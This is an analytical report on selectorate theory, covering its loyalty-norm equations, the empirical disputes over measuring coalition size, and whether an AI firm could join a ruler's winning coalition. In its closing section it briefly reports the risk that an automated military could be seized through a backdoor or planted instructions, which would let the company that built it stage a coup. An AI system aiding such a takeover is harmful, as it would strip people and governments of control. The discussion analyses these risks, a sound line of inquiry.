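# Selectorate theory and the dominant AI firm as a member of a ruling coalition

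## What does selectorate theory say about how rulers stay in power?

Selectorate theory is a political science theory about how rulers keep office and how their efforts to keep it shape the way they govern. Its premise is that every ruler, elected or not, lasts only as long as she satisfies a group of people who could bring her down. The size of this group matters most. A ruler who needs a few dozen supporters can buy each one's loyalty with favours such as a contract, a monopoly, or immunity from prosecution. A ruler who needs millions has too little money to do this, and does better to spend it on things that reach everyone, such as security and working courts.

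The political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, James Morrow, Randolph Siverson and Alastair Smith developed the theory from the late 1990s. *Policy Failure and Political Survival* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 1999) uses it to explain why some political systems are more prone to bad policy than others, and *An Institutional Explanation of the Democratic Peace*, published the same year, applies it to war. *The Logic of Political Survival* (Bueno de Mesquita, Smith and colleagues, 2003; paperback 2005) illustrates the theory with cases from ancient Sparta to Vichy France and tests it on cross-national statistics, though other scholars dispute the results.

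The supporters in selectorate theory are mostly barons, officers, party members and voters. A company whose AI systems a government relies on and cannot quickly replace would be a more unusual supporter. Whether the theory can include one depends on the model's finer details.

### The people and the goods

The model has a ruler ("she"), a challenger ("he"), and two groups of people, one inside the other.

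The selectorate (S) is everyone with an institutional say in who rules. The winning coalition (W) is the part of the selectorate whose support the ruler needs to stay in power. According to *The Logic of Political Survival*, that support "endows the leadership with political power over the remainder of the selectorate" and over the people who have no say. S and W also stand for the sizes of the two groups, and most of the theory depends on those two numbers.

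*Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001) gives examples of selectorates and winning coalitions. When Richard I of England died in April 1199, the whole selectorate was 197 barons and the pope, who chose among three candidates for the throne. Saddam Hussein's Iraq had a huge selectorate because all adults could vote, but he needed the support of only the Republican Guard and his own clan. In the United States in 1992, Bill Clinton's winning coalition was the 43 percent who voted for him, or perhaps only as many of them as he needed to pass George Bush's 38 percent.

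Rulers reward supporters with private goods and public goods. Private goods, such as state monopolies, kickbacks and access to shops that sell scarce imports, can be given to some people and withheld from others. Public goods, such as property rights, the rule of law and national defence, reach everyone, whether or not they support the ruler. Most real policies mix the two. A defence contract, for example, helps to protect the whole country and also enriches the contractor. How much of it counts as a private good depends on whether the government invites open bids or gives the work to a crony regardless of quality or cost overruns.

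### One round of the contest

*Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) gives the fullest short account of the model. In the model, the same contest for power repeats indefinitely, with a new pool of resources, R, in each round.

The ruler moves first, naming her coalition and offering an amount of public goods for the country and an amount of private goods for each coalition member. She keeps whatever she does not spend, for her own enjoyment or as a reserve.

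The challenger sees the ruler's coalition and offer, then proposes his own. All members of the selectorate simultaneously choose between the two. The ruler loses power only if fewer than W members of her coalition choose her and at least W members of the challenger's coalition choose him. The winner carries out the winning offer, and the round ends.

Each member of the selectorate also has some personal liking for each leader, called affinity, which can come from friendship, shared ideology or anything else unrelated to material rewards. Affinity breaks ties and accounts for much of the result. Everyone knows the affinities for the sitting ruler, but those for the challenger become known only after he takes office.

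In the equilibrium that the authors study, the ruler picks exactly W supporters, the ones who like her best. The challenger's best strategy is to court the least devoted of them, fill the rest of his coalition with W − 1 people from outside hers, and promise to spend all of R. To survive, the ruler needs to match what that promise is worth to the one supporter he is courting. If she does, all her supporters stay. A larger coalition would only cost her more, since under this rule for removing rulers, extra members do not make the challenger's task any harder. The authors suspect that a looser rule, under which she falls as soon as her own support drops below W, would lead her to recruit extra supporters as insurance.

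### Why small coalitions receive private goods

In an example from selectorate theory, a ruler has $1,000 to spend on private or public goods. If she spends all of it on a public good, everyone in society gets a benefit worth $20.

Suppose a ruler has $1,000 and needs 10 supporters. If she divides the money among them as private goods, each gets $100, which they would much rather have than a public good worth $20 to each of them. If she needs 100 supporters, each gets only $10, so they would rather have the public good. The two options are worth the same at 50 supporters, when each would get $20 in private goods.

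The ruler's character and the public good's value to society are the same in both cases. With 10 supporters, she would be foolish to provide the public good, because a challenger could offer those 10 people five times as much. The full model replaces the sudden switch at 50 with a gradual one. It assumes that people value each extra unit of a good less than the last, so rulers always provide some private goods and some public goods, and the share of public goods rises as W rises.

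### The loyalty norm

In most regimes, a ruler can cheaply match a challenger's offer to spend everything, because the challenger cannot guarantee that the money will last.

A challenger needs defectors to win. Once in office, he learns who likes him best and rebuilds his coalition from those people. In the original model, every member of the selectorate is equally likely to be among them before he takes office. There are W places and S candidates, so a defector's chance of keeping a place in the new ruler's long-term coalition, called the inclusion probability q, is W/S. The logic also allows a particular member to have better odds than the rest.

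A potential defector therefore weighs one large payment now against a steady flow of private goods from a ruler who has already chosen her people. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues call the reluctance to defect the loyalty norm, though it comes from fear of losing one's place rather than devotion. The norm grows stronger as W/S shrinks, because a member of a small coalition drawn from a large pool is easy to replace. Their 2001 example was the Soviet Union, where nearly any citizen had some tiny chance of rising, so the leadership could readily replace any disloyal member.

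In 2002 Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues turned this into an equilibrium condition. Let v(m, W) be the value that a coalition member gets when the ruler spends m in the best way on a coalition of size W. Let u(m, W) be the value of the public goods alone, which is what an outsider gets from the same spending. Let δ be the weight that people put on a payoff one round later, so that δ = 0.9 makes a dollar next round worth 90 cents today. Leaving aside affinity, a supporter who stays receives

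v(m, W) / (1 − δ),

which is the same reward in every round, with later ones discounted. A supporter who defects to a successful challenger receives

v(R, W) + [δ / (1 − δ)] × [(W/S) × v(m, W) + (1 − W/S) × u(m, W)].

The first term is the one-time prize, with the whole pool R spent on the new coalition. The rest is the future, in which the new ruler behaves just as the old one did, and the defector is inside the coalition with probability W/S and outside it otherwise. The ruler spends as little as she can without making defection the better deal. Setting the two expressions equal, putting affinity back in and multiplying through by 1 − δ gives the published condition, with its terms in a different order:

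(1 − δW/S) × v(m, W) + a = δ(1 − W/S) × u(m, W) + (1 − δ) × v(R, W).

Here a is the affinity that the least devoted coalition member feels for the ruler, and the authors let it shrink towards zero. The condition holds when W is at most (S + 1)/2, or about half of S. When W is larger, the ruler can survive by denying the challenger a coalition instead of keeping her own together, and several of the predictions reverse. The authors think such systems are rare.

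### What a supporter costs

The condition becomes easy to read in a special case. Suppose that the ruler pays in private goods only, that supporters value each dollar the same, and that affinity is negligible. Then u is zero, v is simply dollars per head, and the condition reduces to

required pay = challenger's offer × (1 − δ) / (1 − δW/S).

Some values, worked out from this formula:

| W/S | Required pay, δ = 0.9 | Required pay, δ = 0.5 |
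|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10.1% of the challenger's offer | 50.3% |
| 0.10 | 11.0% | 52.6% |
| 0.25 | 12.9% | 57.1% |
| 0.50 | 18.2% | 66.7% |

If the ruler with $1,000 and 10 supporters has a selectorate of 1,000 people, W/S is 0.01. The challenger offers each supporter $100, but the ruler can hold them by paying each about $10.09 a round, so she spends about $101 and keeps $899. At δ = 0.9, staying is worth $100.90 to a supporter, the value of receiving $10.09 a round for ever. Defecting is worth about the same, because it brings $100 now plus a one-in-a-hundred chance of $10.09 a round afterwards, which adds about 90 cents.

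In the table, the price of a supporter rises roughly four- to fivefold from left to right, as patience falls, but does not quite double down the left-hand column. Patient supporters are cheap because they care about future rewards, which only the sitting ruler can guarantee them. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues remark that in their theory "patience is not a virtue", in contrast to much of the literature on cooperation, in which a long view helps people reach good outcomes.

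The required pay also has a floor of 1 − δ of the challenger's offer, however large the selectorate. With δ = 0.9, a ruler is already close to that floor when one selector in ten belongs to the coalition, so adding more people to the selectorate saves her almost nothing in this simplified case. Her costs do rise as W/S increases towards one half.

In the opposite special case, all rewards are public goods, so a supporter who loses a place in the coalition loses nothing, because outsiders enjoy the same goods. Then u equals v, the terms with W/S cancel, and the condition becomes m = R, which means the ruler has to spend everything. The ruler can spend less than R only to the extent that supporters have private goods to lose.

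Later work keeps this core. *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith 2008) restates the theory and adds the threat of revolution. To stay in power, the ruler must provide enough now that its value, plus a bonus of [δ / (1 − δ)] × (1 − W/S) times the value of her private goods, at least equals the challenger's best immediate offer. The bonus expresses the loyalty norm as a single term. When there are only private goods and each dollar is valued equally, this condition gives the same pay formula as the 2002 one. The test of survival is simpler in this version, because the ruler falls if any one member of her coalition sides with the challenger.

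In the model's equilibrium the ruler always survives, so the model does not strictly predict how long rulers last. To explain tenure, the authors add the assumption that the money a ruler keeps back helps her through a crisis, so rulers who can keep the most should last the longest. They report that autocrats stay in office about twice as long on average as democrats, and that an autocrat is in most danger in the first years, before supporters have learned whether their places are safe.

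### Where the regimes sit

Selectorate theory classifies the familiar kinds of government by two numbers, the size of the winning coalition (W) and the size of the selectorate (S). These numbers do not define democracy or autocracy in the theory, though regime names tend to match coalition sizes. The theory treats courts, a free press and civil liberties as expected consequences of a large coalition.

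| Regime | Selectorate (S) | Winning coalition (W) | W/S | Who is in the selectorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | large | large | up to about one half | all enfranchised citizens |
| Single-party regime | large | small | close to zero | party members, or nearly all citizens |
| Monarchy | small | small | fairly high | nobles, such as the 197 barons of 1199 |
| Military junta | small | small | fairly high | officers of sufficient rank |

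The $1,000 example can be extended to the regimes in the table. A party chief who needs 10 people out of 1,000 pays about $10 each, as above, and keeps $899. A monarch or junta leader who needs 10 out of 20 must pay about $18 each, because her supporters have an even chance of a place under the next ruler, and she keeps about $818. An elected leader who needs 100 out of 200 has enough supporters to make public goods the better buy, and in this crude version she must spend the full $1,000. The numbers are less extreme in the full model, but the order is the same: rulers with a small W and a large S spend the least on their backers and keep the most.

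A small selectorate is thus expensive for the ruler, even though the public benefits little. *The Logic of Political Survival* applies this to Afghanistan after the American intervention, where Hamid Karzai's interim government needed the backing of a few tribal leaders from a small pool. The book predicted that such a ruler would spend heavily on supporters, provide little for the general welfare, and be unusually ready to trade policy for foreign aid.

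The single-party row is the least settled. In 2001 the theory's authors put close to the whole Soviet electorate in the selectorate, but their 2002 paper limits a single-party system's selectorate to party members. What a ruler must give supporters to keep them loyal hardly depends on which is right, so long as W is tiny beside either figure, but the difference shows how much the counts rely on judgement. *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* questions whether the concepts of selectorate and winning coalition are much use in authoritarian systems where formal rules for changing leaders are absent or do not matter.

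A ruler wants a small winning coalition (W) and a large selectorate (S). Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues use this to explain why some autocracies hold rigged elections with universal suffrage. The vote gives everyone a faint hope of joining the coalition, and the rigging keeps the coalition small. People outside the coalition want a large W and a small S because they receive only public goods.

Coalition members always gain from a smaller selectorate, because it makes each of them harder to replace. Enlarging the coalition divides the private goods among more people, but it also weakens the loyalty norm, so the ruler has to spend more. While the coalition is small, the first effect is larger, and a court will side with its king to keep newcomers out. Past a turning point, the second effect is larger and members gain from further growth, though the ruler never does. This is selectorate theory's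 rough account of how monarchs and their courts can come to disagree over reform.

### Assumptions that matter for an unusual supporter

These results come from a model that treats supporters as alike. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues acknowledged in 2002 that this is a simplification and said they examine it in other models.

Selectorate theory gives every member of the selectorate equal weight, so a ruler who needs ten supporters can use any ten, apart from small differences in affinity. Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues recognize cases that do not fit. They wrote in 2001 that in many Indian constituencies a local patron can deliver a bloc of votes, so party leaders need a few patrons more than they need the voters. They use bloc voting to explain why India scores 0.75 on their index of coalition size, which they compute from a standard data set on political regimes, but generally between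 0.90 and 0.95 on their index of democracy. They say a small group of bloc leaders was also enough in Boss Tweed's New York and in Mexico under the long rule of the PRI. In such places the winning coalition (W) is smaller than the formal rules suggest, and patronage flourishes. But patrons still supply votes, and in principle one patron could replace another. The equal-weight model has no member whose absence would leave the ruler unable to form a coalition. A company that ran the systems behind a state's army or tax office might be such a member. This is an inference from the equal-weight assumption, and Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues do not discuss such a case.

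In the model, every coalition member also receives equal pay. The ruler makes an offer, the members accept or defect, and nobody bargains for a larger share. That is reasonable when members are easy to replace, but much less so when a member knows that the ruler has no replacement for them.

The theory also assumes that members have the same tastes. A general, a landowner and a bank all value a given mix of public and private goods equally, and differ only in how much they like the ruler. She therefore cannot save resources by rewarding one member with something that only that member values, such as access to state data or relief from a particular regulation.

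The last assumption is that the pool of money, R, is the same in every round, whoever sits in the coalition and whatever the ruler does. Extensions with taxes relax this assumption, and in them rulers with small coalitions set high rates and then compensate or exempt coalition members. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith later let public goods make citizens more productive, so that a ruler who restricts education or free movement also cuts her own tax revenue. They distinguish this revenue from "free resources" such as oil rents and foreign aid, which arrive whether or not citizens work. The size of the pool does not depend on any particular supporter in any of these versions, so a ruler who loses a coalition member loses only that member's backing.

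## How well does the theory stand up to evidence and criticism?

To test the theory across many countries, researchers need to know the size of each ruler's winning coalition, but nobody has a list of the people each ruler depends on. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues estimated the size from published data on political institutions. The estimates are rough, and the first statistical tests that used them contained a serious error. The team later retested the theory without the error and built a new measure, but they and their critics still disagree about how much the results show.

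### Measuring the coalition

*The Logic of Political Survival* bases its coalition score, W, mostly on Polity, a data set that rates countries' political institutions. *Ethnic winning coalitions and the political economy of aid* (Bormann, Eichenauer and Hug, 2016) sets out the scoring rule. A government gets one point if it is not military, one if its chief executive did not inherit the post or win it in a rigged election, one if recruitment to the post is open, and one if parties compete for power. W is the total divided by four. The point for civilian rule uses a variable from the political scientist Arthur Banks, and the other three use Polity. The selectorate score, S, depends only on the legislature. It is 0 if there is no legislature, 0.5 if the legislature is appointed and 1 if it is elected.

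A democracy with competing parties therefore scores 1 on both. A civilian king who inherited his throne and allows no parties scores 0.25 on W, whether he depends on five cousins or five hundred nobles. The book describes these measures as "crude and primitive", but good enough to show whether politics broadly follows the theory.

The winning coalition (W) is by definition part of the selectorate (S), yet Bormann and colleagues count 1,513 observations out of 12,459 in which the scores put W above S. The scores also treat all full democracies as having the same coalition size. *Building Blocks of Politics*, an online overview of the theory, quotes a passage from its originators that shows why this is wrong. In a two-party parliamentary system with first-past-the-post elections, a prime minister needs the support of half the legislators, and each of them needs about half the voters in a district,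 so the prime minister needs only about a quarter of the selectorate.

The biggest problem for comparing regimes is that W and W/S have a correlation of 0.99 in these data. Clarke and Stone (2008) conclude in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* that the two are identical for statistical purposes. The theory depends on the difference between them, because only W/S distinguishes a single-party chief from a junta leader with an equally small coalition.

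Bormann and colleagues propose a measure based on ethnic groups instead. Their S is the share of the population that belongs to groups free from political discrimination, and their W is the share that belongs to groups represented in the executive. Both can take any value from 0 to 1, and W can never exceed S. They consider the measure a valid alternative after using it to repeat earlier studies of foreign aid. But it relies on the assumption that ethnicity organises politics, and it counts everyone in a represented group as part of the coalition. A dictator from a large ethnic group would appear to have a large coalition even if he needed the support of only a dozen generals.

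### The error in the first tests

W, the size of the winning coalition, has a correlation of about 0.8 with democracy, so critics might see it as democracy under another name. To address this objection, *The Logic of Political Survival* reported that W still mattered after controlling for democracy. Clarke and Stone found that the book's method had not controlled for democracy at all.

The usual way to separate two related causes is to put both in the same regression. If countries with large coalitions spend more and are also more democratic, the regression attributes the shared part to neither variable. It attributes to W only the differences in spending that go with differences in W among equally democratic countries. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues instead ran a preliminary regression to predict each country's democracy score from W and S. In the main regression, they replaced democracy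 with the residuals, the part of the score that the prediction missed. Because the residuals are uncorrelated with W, the main regression attributed everything W shared with democracy to W.

The algebra is short if S is left out. Suppose that spending depends on W and on democracy, D:

spending = b₀ + b₁W + b₂D + error,

and that D itself goes up with W:

D = g₀ + gW + r,

where r is the residual. Putting the second equation into the first gives

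spending = (b₀ + b₂g₀) + (b₁ + g × b₂)W + b₂r + error.

A regression on W and r therefore gives b₁ + g × b₂ instead of b₁, the effect of W. A regression that leaves democracy out gives the same result. Income, measured as the logarithm of GDP, was treated the same way.

In Clarke and Stone's example of national savings, the book's method gave W a coefficient of 12.6, when the correct coefficient was −2.6. The error of 15.2 came from omitting the effects of democracy (−7.8) and income (23.0).

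The test of government spending had 2,373 observations. W, the measure of coalition size, runs from 0 to 1, so its coefficient is the estimated difference in spending between the smallest and largest coalitions, with the other variables held constant. In the original test, governments with the largest coalitions spent 2.32 percentage points of GDP more than those with the smallest. When the actual democracy and income variables replaced the residuals, they spent 4.47 points less, a statistically significant result that is the opposite of what the theory predicts.

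The theory also implies that, for a given W, a larger selectorate should mean fewer public goods, because supporters are easier to replace. In the same spending regression, the coefficient on S is positive both before the correction (3.10) and after it (4.35). This counts against the loyalty norm, though S is scored only by how a country chooses its legislature, which is weak evidence of how replaceable a ruler's supporters are.

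Clarke and Stone (2006), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, a longer draft of the same article, report more of the re-estimated results:

| Outcome | Original coefficient on W | Corrected coefficient | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government spending, % of GDP | 2.32 | −4.47 | Yes, in the wrong direction |
| Economic growth | 1.73 | −0.50 | No |
| Political rights, seven-point scale | 5.85 | 1.23 | Yes |
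| Illiteracy, % | −36.41 | −12.55 | Yes |
| Life expectancy, years | 13.45 | 2.74 | Yes |
| Construction, used as a sign of private payoffs | −12.43 | −9.17 | No |

Of the 70 coefficients that Clarke and Stone checked, 28 were no longer significant and another 5 were significant with the opposite sign. The old method had exaggerated the effect of coalition size in 64 of the 70.

Some of the worst-affected results were for civil liberties, political rights, transparency and peace, which the book treats as the most important public goods for testing the theory. Larger coalitions were no longer associated with peace, and in one version of the test they were associated with war. Results for the more ordinary public goods held up better. Three of the four education measures and seven of the ten health measures remained significant, though most of the effects were much smaller.

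None of the book's three measures of private goods (black markets, construction and corruption) was significant after the correction. The coefficient for corruption fell from 4.87 to 0.68. The construction result is less damaging to the theory, because its coefficient shrank by only about a quarter while its standard error grew by more than 70 percent. The data were too noisy to show whether the construction relationship holds.

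Clarke and Stone also tried a better measure of W/S from the political scientist G. Bingham Powell, the share of the electorate that voted for the parties that formed the government. It covers twenty countries between 1967 and 1994. Of 32 tests, 2 supported the theory, 10 contradicted it, 17 showed no significant effect and 3 had too little data. However, Powell was studying democracies, so his measure covers no rulers with small coalitions, about whom the theory makes its most distinctive claims.

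### The reply and a new measure

The theory's originators replied in the *American Political Science Review*, which had also published the critique. In *Retesting Selectorate Theory*, Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2008) accept the criticism of their use of residuals but reject the conclusion that coalition size does not predict public and private goods. They ran new tests without residuals, controlling for the elements of democracy that are not part of W. Coalition size had a significant effect in the predicted direction for 28 of 31 public goods and private benefits, and it explained more of the variation than the other elements of democracy did for 25 of the 31.

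These results seem to conflict with Clarke and Stone's, but the two sides controlled for different things. The Polity democracy score and W share some components, so controlling for the whole score, as Clarke and Stone did, also removes part of the variation in W. Controlling only for the elements outside W credits W with any effect of open recruitment and competing parties, whatever the reason for that effect. Supporters of the theory can say that these institutions matter because they force rulers to please more people, while critics can say that they matter in other ways, such as by exposing rulers to scrutiny. Neither set of regressions can settle this, because nobody had counted the people whose support each ruler needed.

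Gallagher and Hanson (2013), in *Authoritarian Survival, Resilience, and the Selectorate Theory*, remained sceptical after the reply because of these measurement problems. They cite Hanson's work on coalition size and ethnic diversity, which found only weak and inconsistent evidence that W has an effect on public goods beyond what ordinary measures of political rights and competition capture.

*A new indicator of coalition size* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2022) replaced the old score with one built from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project that compiles expert ratings of political institutions. The paper compared the new score with eight widely used indicators of regime type to see which best accounted for 30 measures of government policy. It used two standard methods of comparing statistical models, the Vuong test, which tests whether one model fits the data significantly better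 than another, and the Akaike information criterion, which balances fit against the number of parameters.

The new indicator generally did better than its rivals across all regimes, among democracies alone and among non-democracies alone. The result for non-democracies matters most for the old objection that W merely separates democracies from dictatorships, because a measure that did only that would explain little among dictatorships. Still, the test only compares indicators, so even the best one may not explain much. Two of the theory's originators designed both the indicator and the test.

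Some support comes from outside that group. *The Accountability Effects of Political Institutions and Capitalism on Interstate Conflict* argues that a ruler who answers to many people should start disputes with other states mainly when she is likely to win, and that earlier tests were flawed because they missed this condition. It found robust support for this claim about large coalitions, but not for a rival claim that capitalism has the same effect.

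Bausch's *Coalition Formation and Selectorate Theory* reports a laboratory experiment that bears more directly on loyalty. Groups competed for a prize, which the winning leader distributed. According to a published summary, leaders who needed only a few supporters rewarded only those people and kept their loyalty over time, while backing a leader who needed a large coalition brought no future advantage. The experiment avoids confusing W with democracy because the researcher sets the size of the coalition, but it cannot show that a general or a minister would behave like the participants.

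A V-Dem policy brief describes newer data on the social groups that support and oppose each regime, including their identity, location and size. These data would allow a more direct test of the theory than any built from institutional scores.

### Objections about autocracies

In *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, Mary Gallagher and Jonathan Hanson make the most sustained case against using the theory for dictatorships. As mentioned earlier, they doubt that its two main concepts apply to regimes without working rules of succession. They also argue that the flawed measures of W and S undermine the book's findings, including its central claims about how long rulers survive. Finally, they argue that the theory's assumptions are too restrictive, which makes its idea of a selectorate less useful than earlier versions.

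Their 2013 chapter develops the third objection with cases from East Asia. The book gives China, Vietnam and North Korea identical scores on W and S for nearly the whole period covered, yet China and Vietnam went from economic failure to rapid growth while North Korea stayed poor. The scores also imply that the Philippines should have grown considerably faster than Taiwan or South Korea between 1950 and 1970, but it grew more slowly.

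Gallagher and Hanson give two reasons for these failures. The first is that the theory gives too little weight to people outside the selectorate. The 2003 model does not include revolutions. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith added them later, but their model still treats public goods as one quantity, so a ruler in the model cannot build schools while censoring the press. If her coalition is small, her best response to a threat of revolution is to cut all public goods, because some of them, such as freedom of speech and assembly, help people to organise.

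In practice, many dictators combine concessions with repression. Between 1997 and 2001, Chinese state-owned enterprises laid off more than 30 million people, and many observers expected mass unrest. The government often gave striking workers their back pay and pensions, and arrested the organisers. It also expanded unemployment insurance and a guaranteed minimum income. Protests rarely spread beyond one workplace and never crossed regional boundaries.

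Bueno de Mesquita, one of the theory's originators, came close to accepting this point. He and George Downs wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that autocrats can provide the public goods that help the economy while holding back those that help opponents coordinate, such as a free press and access to higher education. Gallagher and Hanson note that the article explains China's success without mentioning the selectorate or the winning coalition.

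Their other reason is that who is in the coalition matters at least as much as how many. In the original model, all supporters have the same preferences, so one small coalition should behave much like another. In South Korea and Taiwan, small alliances of officials and industrialists wanted growth, and they invested in education and infrastructure while repressing labour. In China, Deng Xiaoping and his allies barely changed the number of people at the top, but they brought more provincial officials who benefited from market reform into the party's Central Committee. Vietnamese reformers similarly raised their share of Central Committee seats by dividing provinces.

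Gallagher and Hanson contrast the theory with the work of the economist Douglass North, who argues that rulers fear offending powerful groups and so agree to property rights that favour those groups, even when this makes the economy less efficient. A ruler's concessions then depend on what her strongest supporters want.

These cases show that a small coalition does not always lead to poor schools or a stagnant economy, contrary to what simpler versions of the theory suggest. They do not refute the claim that small coalitions lead to more private goods. South Korean industrialists gained a great deal from their alliance with the state, and a country can grow quickly while its rulers enrich their friends.

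### When supporters outlast the ruler

In *Strongmen and Straw Men*, Jessica Weeks (2012) gives a reason to doubt that supporters in every dictatorship fear losing their places when the ruler falls. She studies decisions to start wars, and argues that institutions in some dictatorships let insiders hold the leader to account for those decisions. Civilian insiders are more sceptical of using force than the officers who form the core of a military junta. In personalist regimes, where one leader dominates, no group of insiders can effectively restrain him.

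UW–Madison's *Jessica Weeks*, a short university profile, describes the categories in her 2014 book. Bosses and strongmen are leaders without checks, such as Saddam Hussein. The influential people are military elites in juntas and political elites in machines.

Insiders who can punish a leader presumably expect to keep some influence after he goes, since punishing him would be reckless if they would fall with him. This is why the theory has trouble with machines. A party regime with a tiny coalition and a huge selectorate should have the most frightened and obedient insiders, but Weeks expects some party elites to constrain their leader. Selectorate theory can accommodate her point, because it allows some supporters a better chance than W/S of staying on under a new ruler, but then W/S no longer predicts how loyal supporters will be. A researcher would have to find out whether the party,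 the army or some other body protects its members when the leader changes.

### Which criticisms matter for one company

No test described here includes a company as a coalition member, so what follows is inference. The measures also could not detect a company's membership. If a ruler came to depend on an AI firm, or used its systems to do without half of her generals, her country's W score would stay the same as long as the country's elections, parties and military status did not change.

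The dispute over residuals matters less for a claim about one company than for the theory as a whole, because it concerns average differences between countries in outcomes such as literacy and growth. The part about private goods does matter, since a ruler with a small coalition would offer these to a firm. The evidence on private goods disappeared in Clarke and Stone's re-estimates and reappeared in the 2008 reply, so it is weaker than the evidence on health and education.

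Gallagher and Hanson's point about the composition of the coalition matters more. The model assumes identical tastes, so it cannot represent a company that wants something different from what generals want. North's account fits this case better. If the firm is powerful enough, the ruler may write rules in its favour, and the effect on everyone else depends on what the firm wants.

Weeks's argument raises a further problem. If the state would need the firm's systems whoever was in charge, the firm would have little reason to fear a change of ruler. Under the pay formula given earlier, the ruler has to match the challenger's offer to a supporter who is certain to keep her place, so the loyalty discount disappears however small the coalition is.

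The speaker in Harvard Growth Lab's talk *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability* applies the theory to corporations as well as governments, with shareholders as the selectorate, and says that a coalition can be made up of blocs. A firm might therefore count as a bloc whose chief executive has her own coalition to satisfy. However, the talk does not test whether a firm behaves as a single supporter would.

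The theory is safest to use for the direction of its main prediction, that rulers who need fewer supporters tend to provide fewer public goods and rely more on private favours. The 2008 retest and the 2022 comparison both support this, and Clarke and Stone's corrected results still show it, more weakly, for most of the health and education measures. The evidence does not support an exact figure for coalition size or for the share of a challenger's offer that a ruler must match. The predicted difference between a single-party regime and a junta with an equally small coalition comes mainly from the model, because the first data could not separate W from W/S.

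## What could an AI firm give a ruler, and what could the ruler give it?

An AI firm can matter to a ruler in three ways, and selectorate theory has different implications for each. The firm is a member of the winning coalition if the ruler would lose power if it backed her challenger. It is a supplier if it sells her useful tools but she could stay in power without its support. It is a substitute if its AI does the work of people whose support she used to need. This report infers these distinctions from the theory's definition of the coalition, and they are not part of the original theory.

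A company that ran the only software through which an army's units receive orders and fuel would be a member of the ruling coalition. If it could cut off the ruler and connect a challenger, the ruler would need its support. An ordinary supplier is easier to replace. In China, 1,095 facial-recognition companies won at least one public security contract between 2013 and 2019, according to *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), so a police chief who fell out with one could hire another. The study also shows the technology replacing police officers on a small scale, since departments that bought it hired fewer officers a year later. No ruler depends on a single patrol officer, but a police commander with fewer officers has less to bargain with.

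A firm's position can change with the terms of the sale. It remains a supplier if the ruler can run the software without the firm's help, however many people the software replaces, but it gains some of the leverage those people had if it has to keep running the software.

Most writing on AI and political power is about AI replacing the people rulers depend on. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), even dictators need supporters to administer the state and prevent uprisings, and those supporters can abandon them. AI that obeyed the dictator and did the same work would remove this check. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) makes a similar argument about the whole population. States serve their citizens partly because they need their labour, taxes and military service, and AI could end that need.

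Few writers connect AI with selectorate theory by name. *On selectorate theory and the narrowing window*, a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that AI will reduce the number of people a coalition needs and that political systems will then favour smaller groups. It offers no model or data and does not consider the companies that own the AI as possible supporters. *The Veto Variable* (2026) uses the theory only as an analogy for an AI system whose objective tolerates severe harm to a few people because the interests of the many outweigh that harm. No published model appears to put an AI company in the winning coalition.

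### Who acts for the firm?

In the model, each member of the selectorate chooses between the ruler and the challenger. A company has no vote in most systems, and the people who could choose on its behalf may want different things.

A founder who holds most of the voting shares is the closest equivalent to one of King Richard's barons, because he can decide alone and the ruler can reward or threaten him personally. Beraja and colleagues give the example of Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, whom the Chinese authorities detained for months after he angered the Communist Party. If a founder lacks control, the board can overrule or dismiss him. Investors care mainly about returns, and some live abroad, outside the selectorate. Engineers usually have no formal say, but the systems may fail if enough of them leave.

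In selectorate theory, the people who matter are those who can withhold the service or transfer it to a challenger. If a founder can do this only with his engineers' cooperation, the ruler has to satisfy both, and the firm counts as two supporters. If the engineers will follow the founder whatever he decides, the firm is a bloc, much like the voters an Indian patron delivers.

Egorov and Sonin (2024), in *Authoritarian Institutions*, warn against reading models with a few players as descriptions of real dictatorships, which consist of organisations and networks. Karpa, Klarl and Rochlitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data*, treat high-tech firms as one actor alongside the regime and the public. But the firms in their framework only receive data and innovate. They never choose between rulers, so they are suppliers rather than members of a ruling coalition.

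Investors can have a lot at stake in one ruler's survival. Egorov and Sonin cite a 2001 study by Raymond Fisman, which found that shares in companies connected to Indonesia's President Suharto fell further than others on bad news about his health. They also cite research on Chile by González and Prem (2020), which found that firms linked to Augusto Pinochet's regime had benefited from favouritism despite being relatively unproductive. Once these firms learned that the dictatorship would end, they expanded their capacity, made higher profits and borrowed more from the main state-owned bank. Firms that can adapt like this have less reason to stay loyal to a failing ruler.

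### What the firm can supply

Surveillance is the best-documented service. A 2018 contract between an AI firm and a city police department in Heilongjiang province required a facial-recognition system covering at least 30 million people. Karpa and colleagues argue that surveillance makes repression and co-optation cheaper and more precise, so a ruler can spend less on the public and still prevent a revolt. In selectorate theory, the threat of revolution is one of the few reasons a ruler with a small coalition has to care about people outside it.

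AI could also supply force, through automated weapons and the systems that command them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that someone could take over an automated military through a backdoor, a cyberattack or instructions planted by insiders. The company that built the system would have the best opportunity to do this, so a ruler who replaced her generals with its AI might exchange the risk of a coup by the generals for the risk of one by the company.

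AI has begun to change administrative work such as censorship. Karpa and colleagues describe Chinese internet censorship in the early 2010s as mostly manual work by thousands of party and police employees. Deep learning has since begun to assist these censors and sometimes replace them.

Persuasion matters most where the ruler needs many supporters. *Polarization by Design* (2025) models how an elite would behave as AI makes persuasion cheaper, if it needs the support of at least half the public to carry out its preferred policy. When opinion is close to evenly split, the elite needs to persuade only a tiny share of people. In selectorate theory, successful persuasion would presumably increase affinity, the liking for the ruler that appears as *a* in the equilibrium condition. A supporter who likes the ruler more will accept a smaller reward, so AI could reduce what the ruler must spend on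 a coalition without making the coalition smaller.

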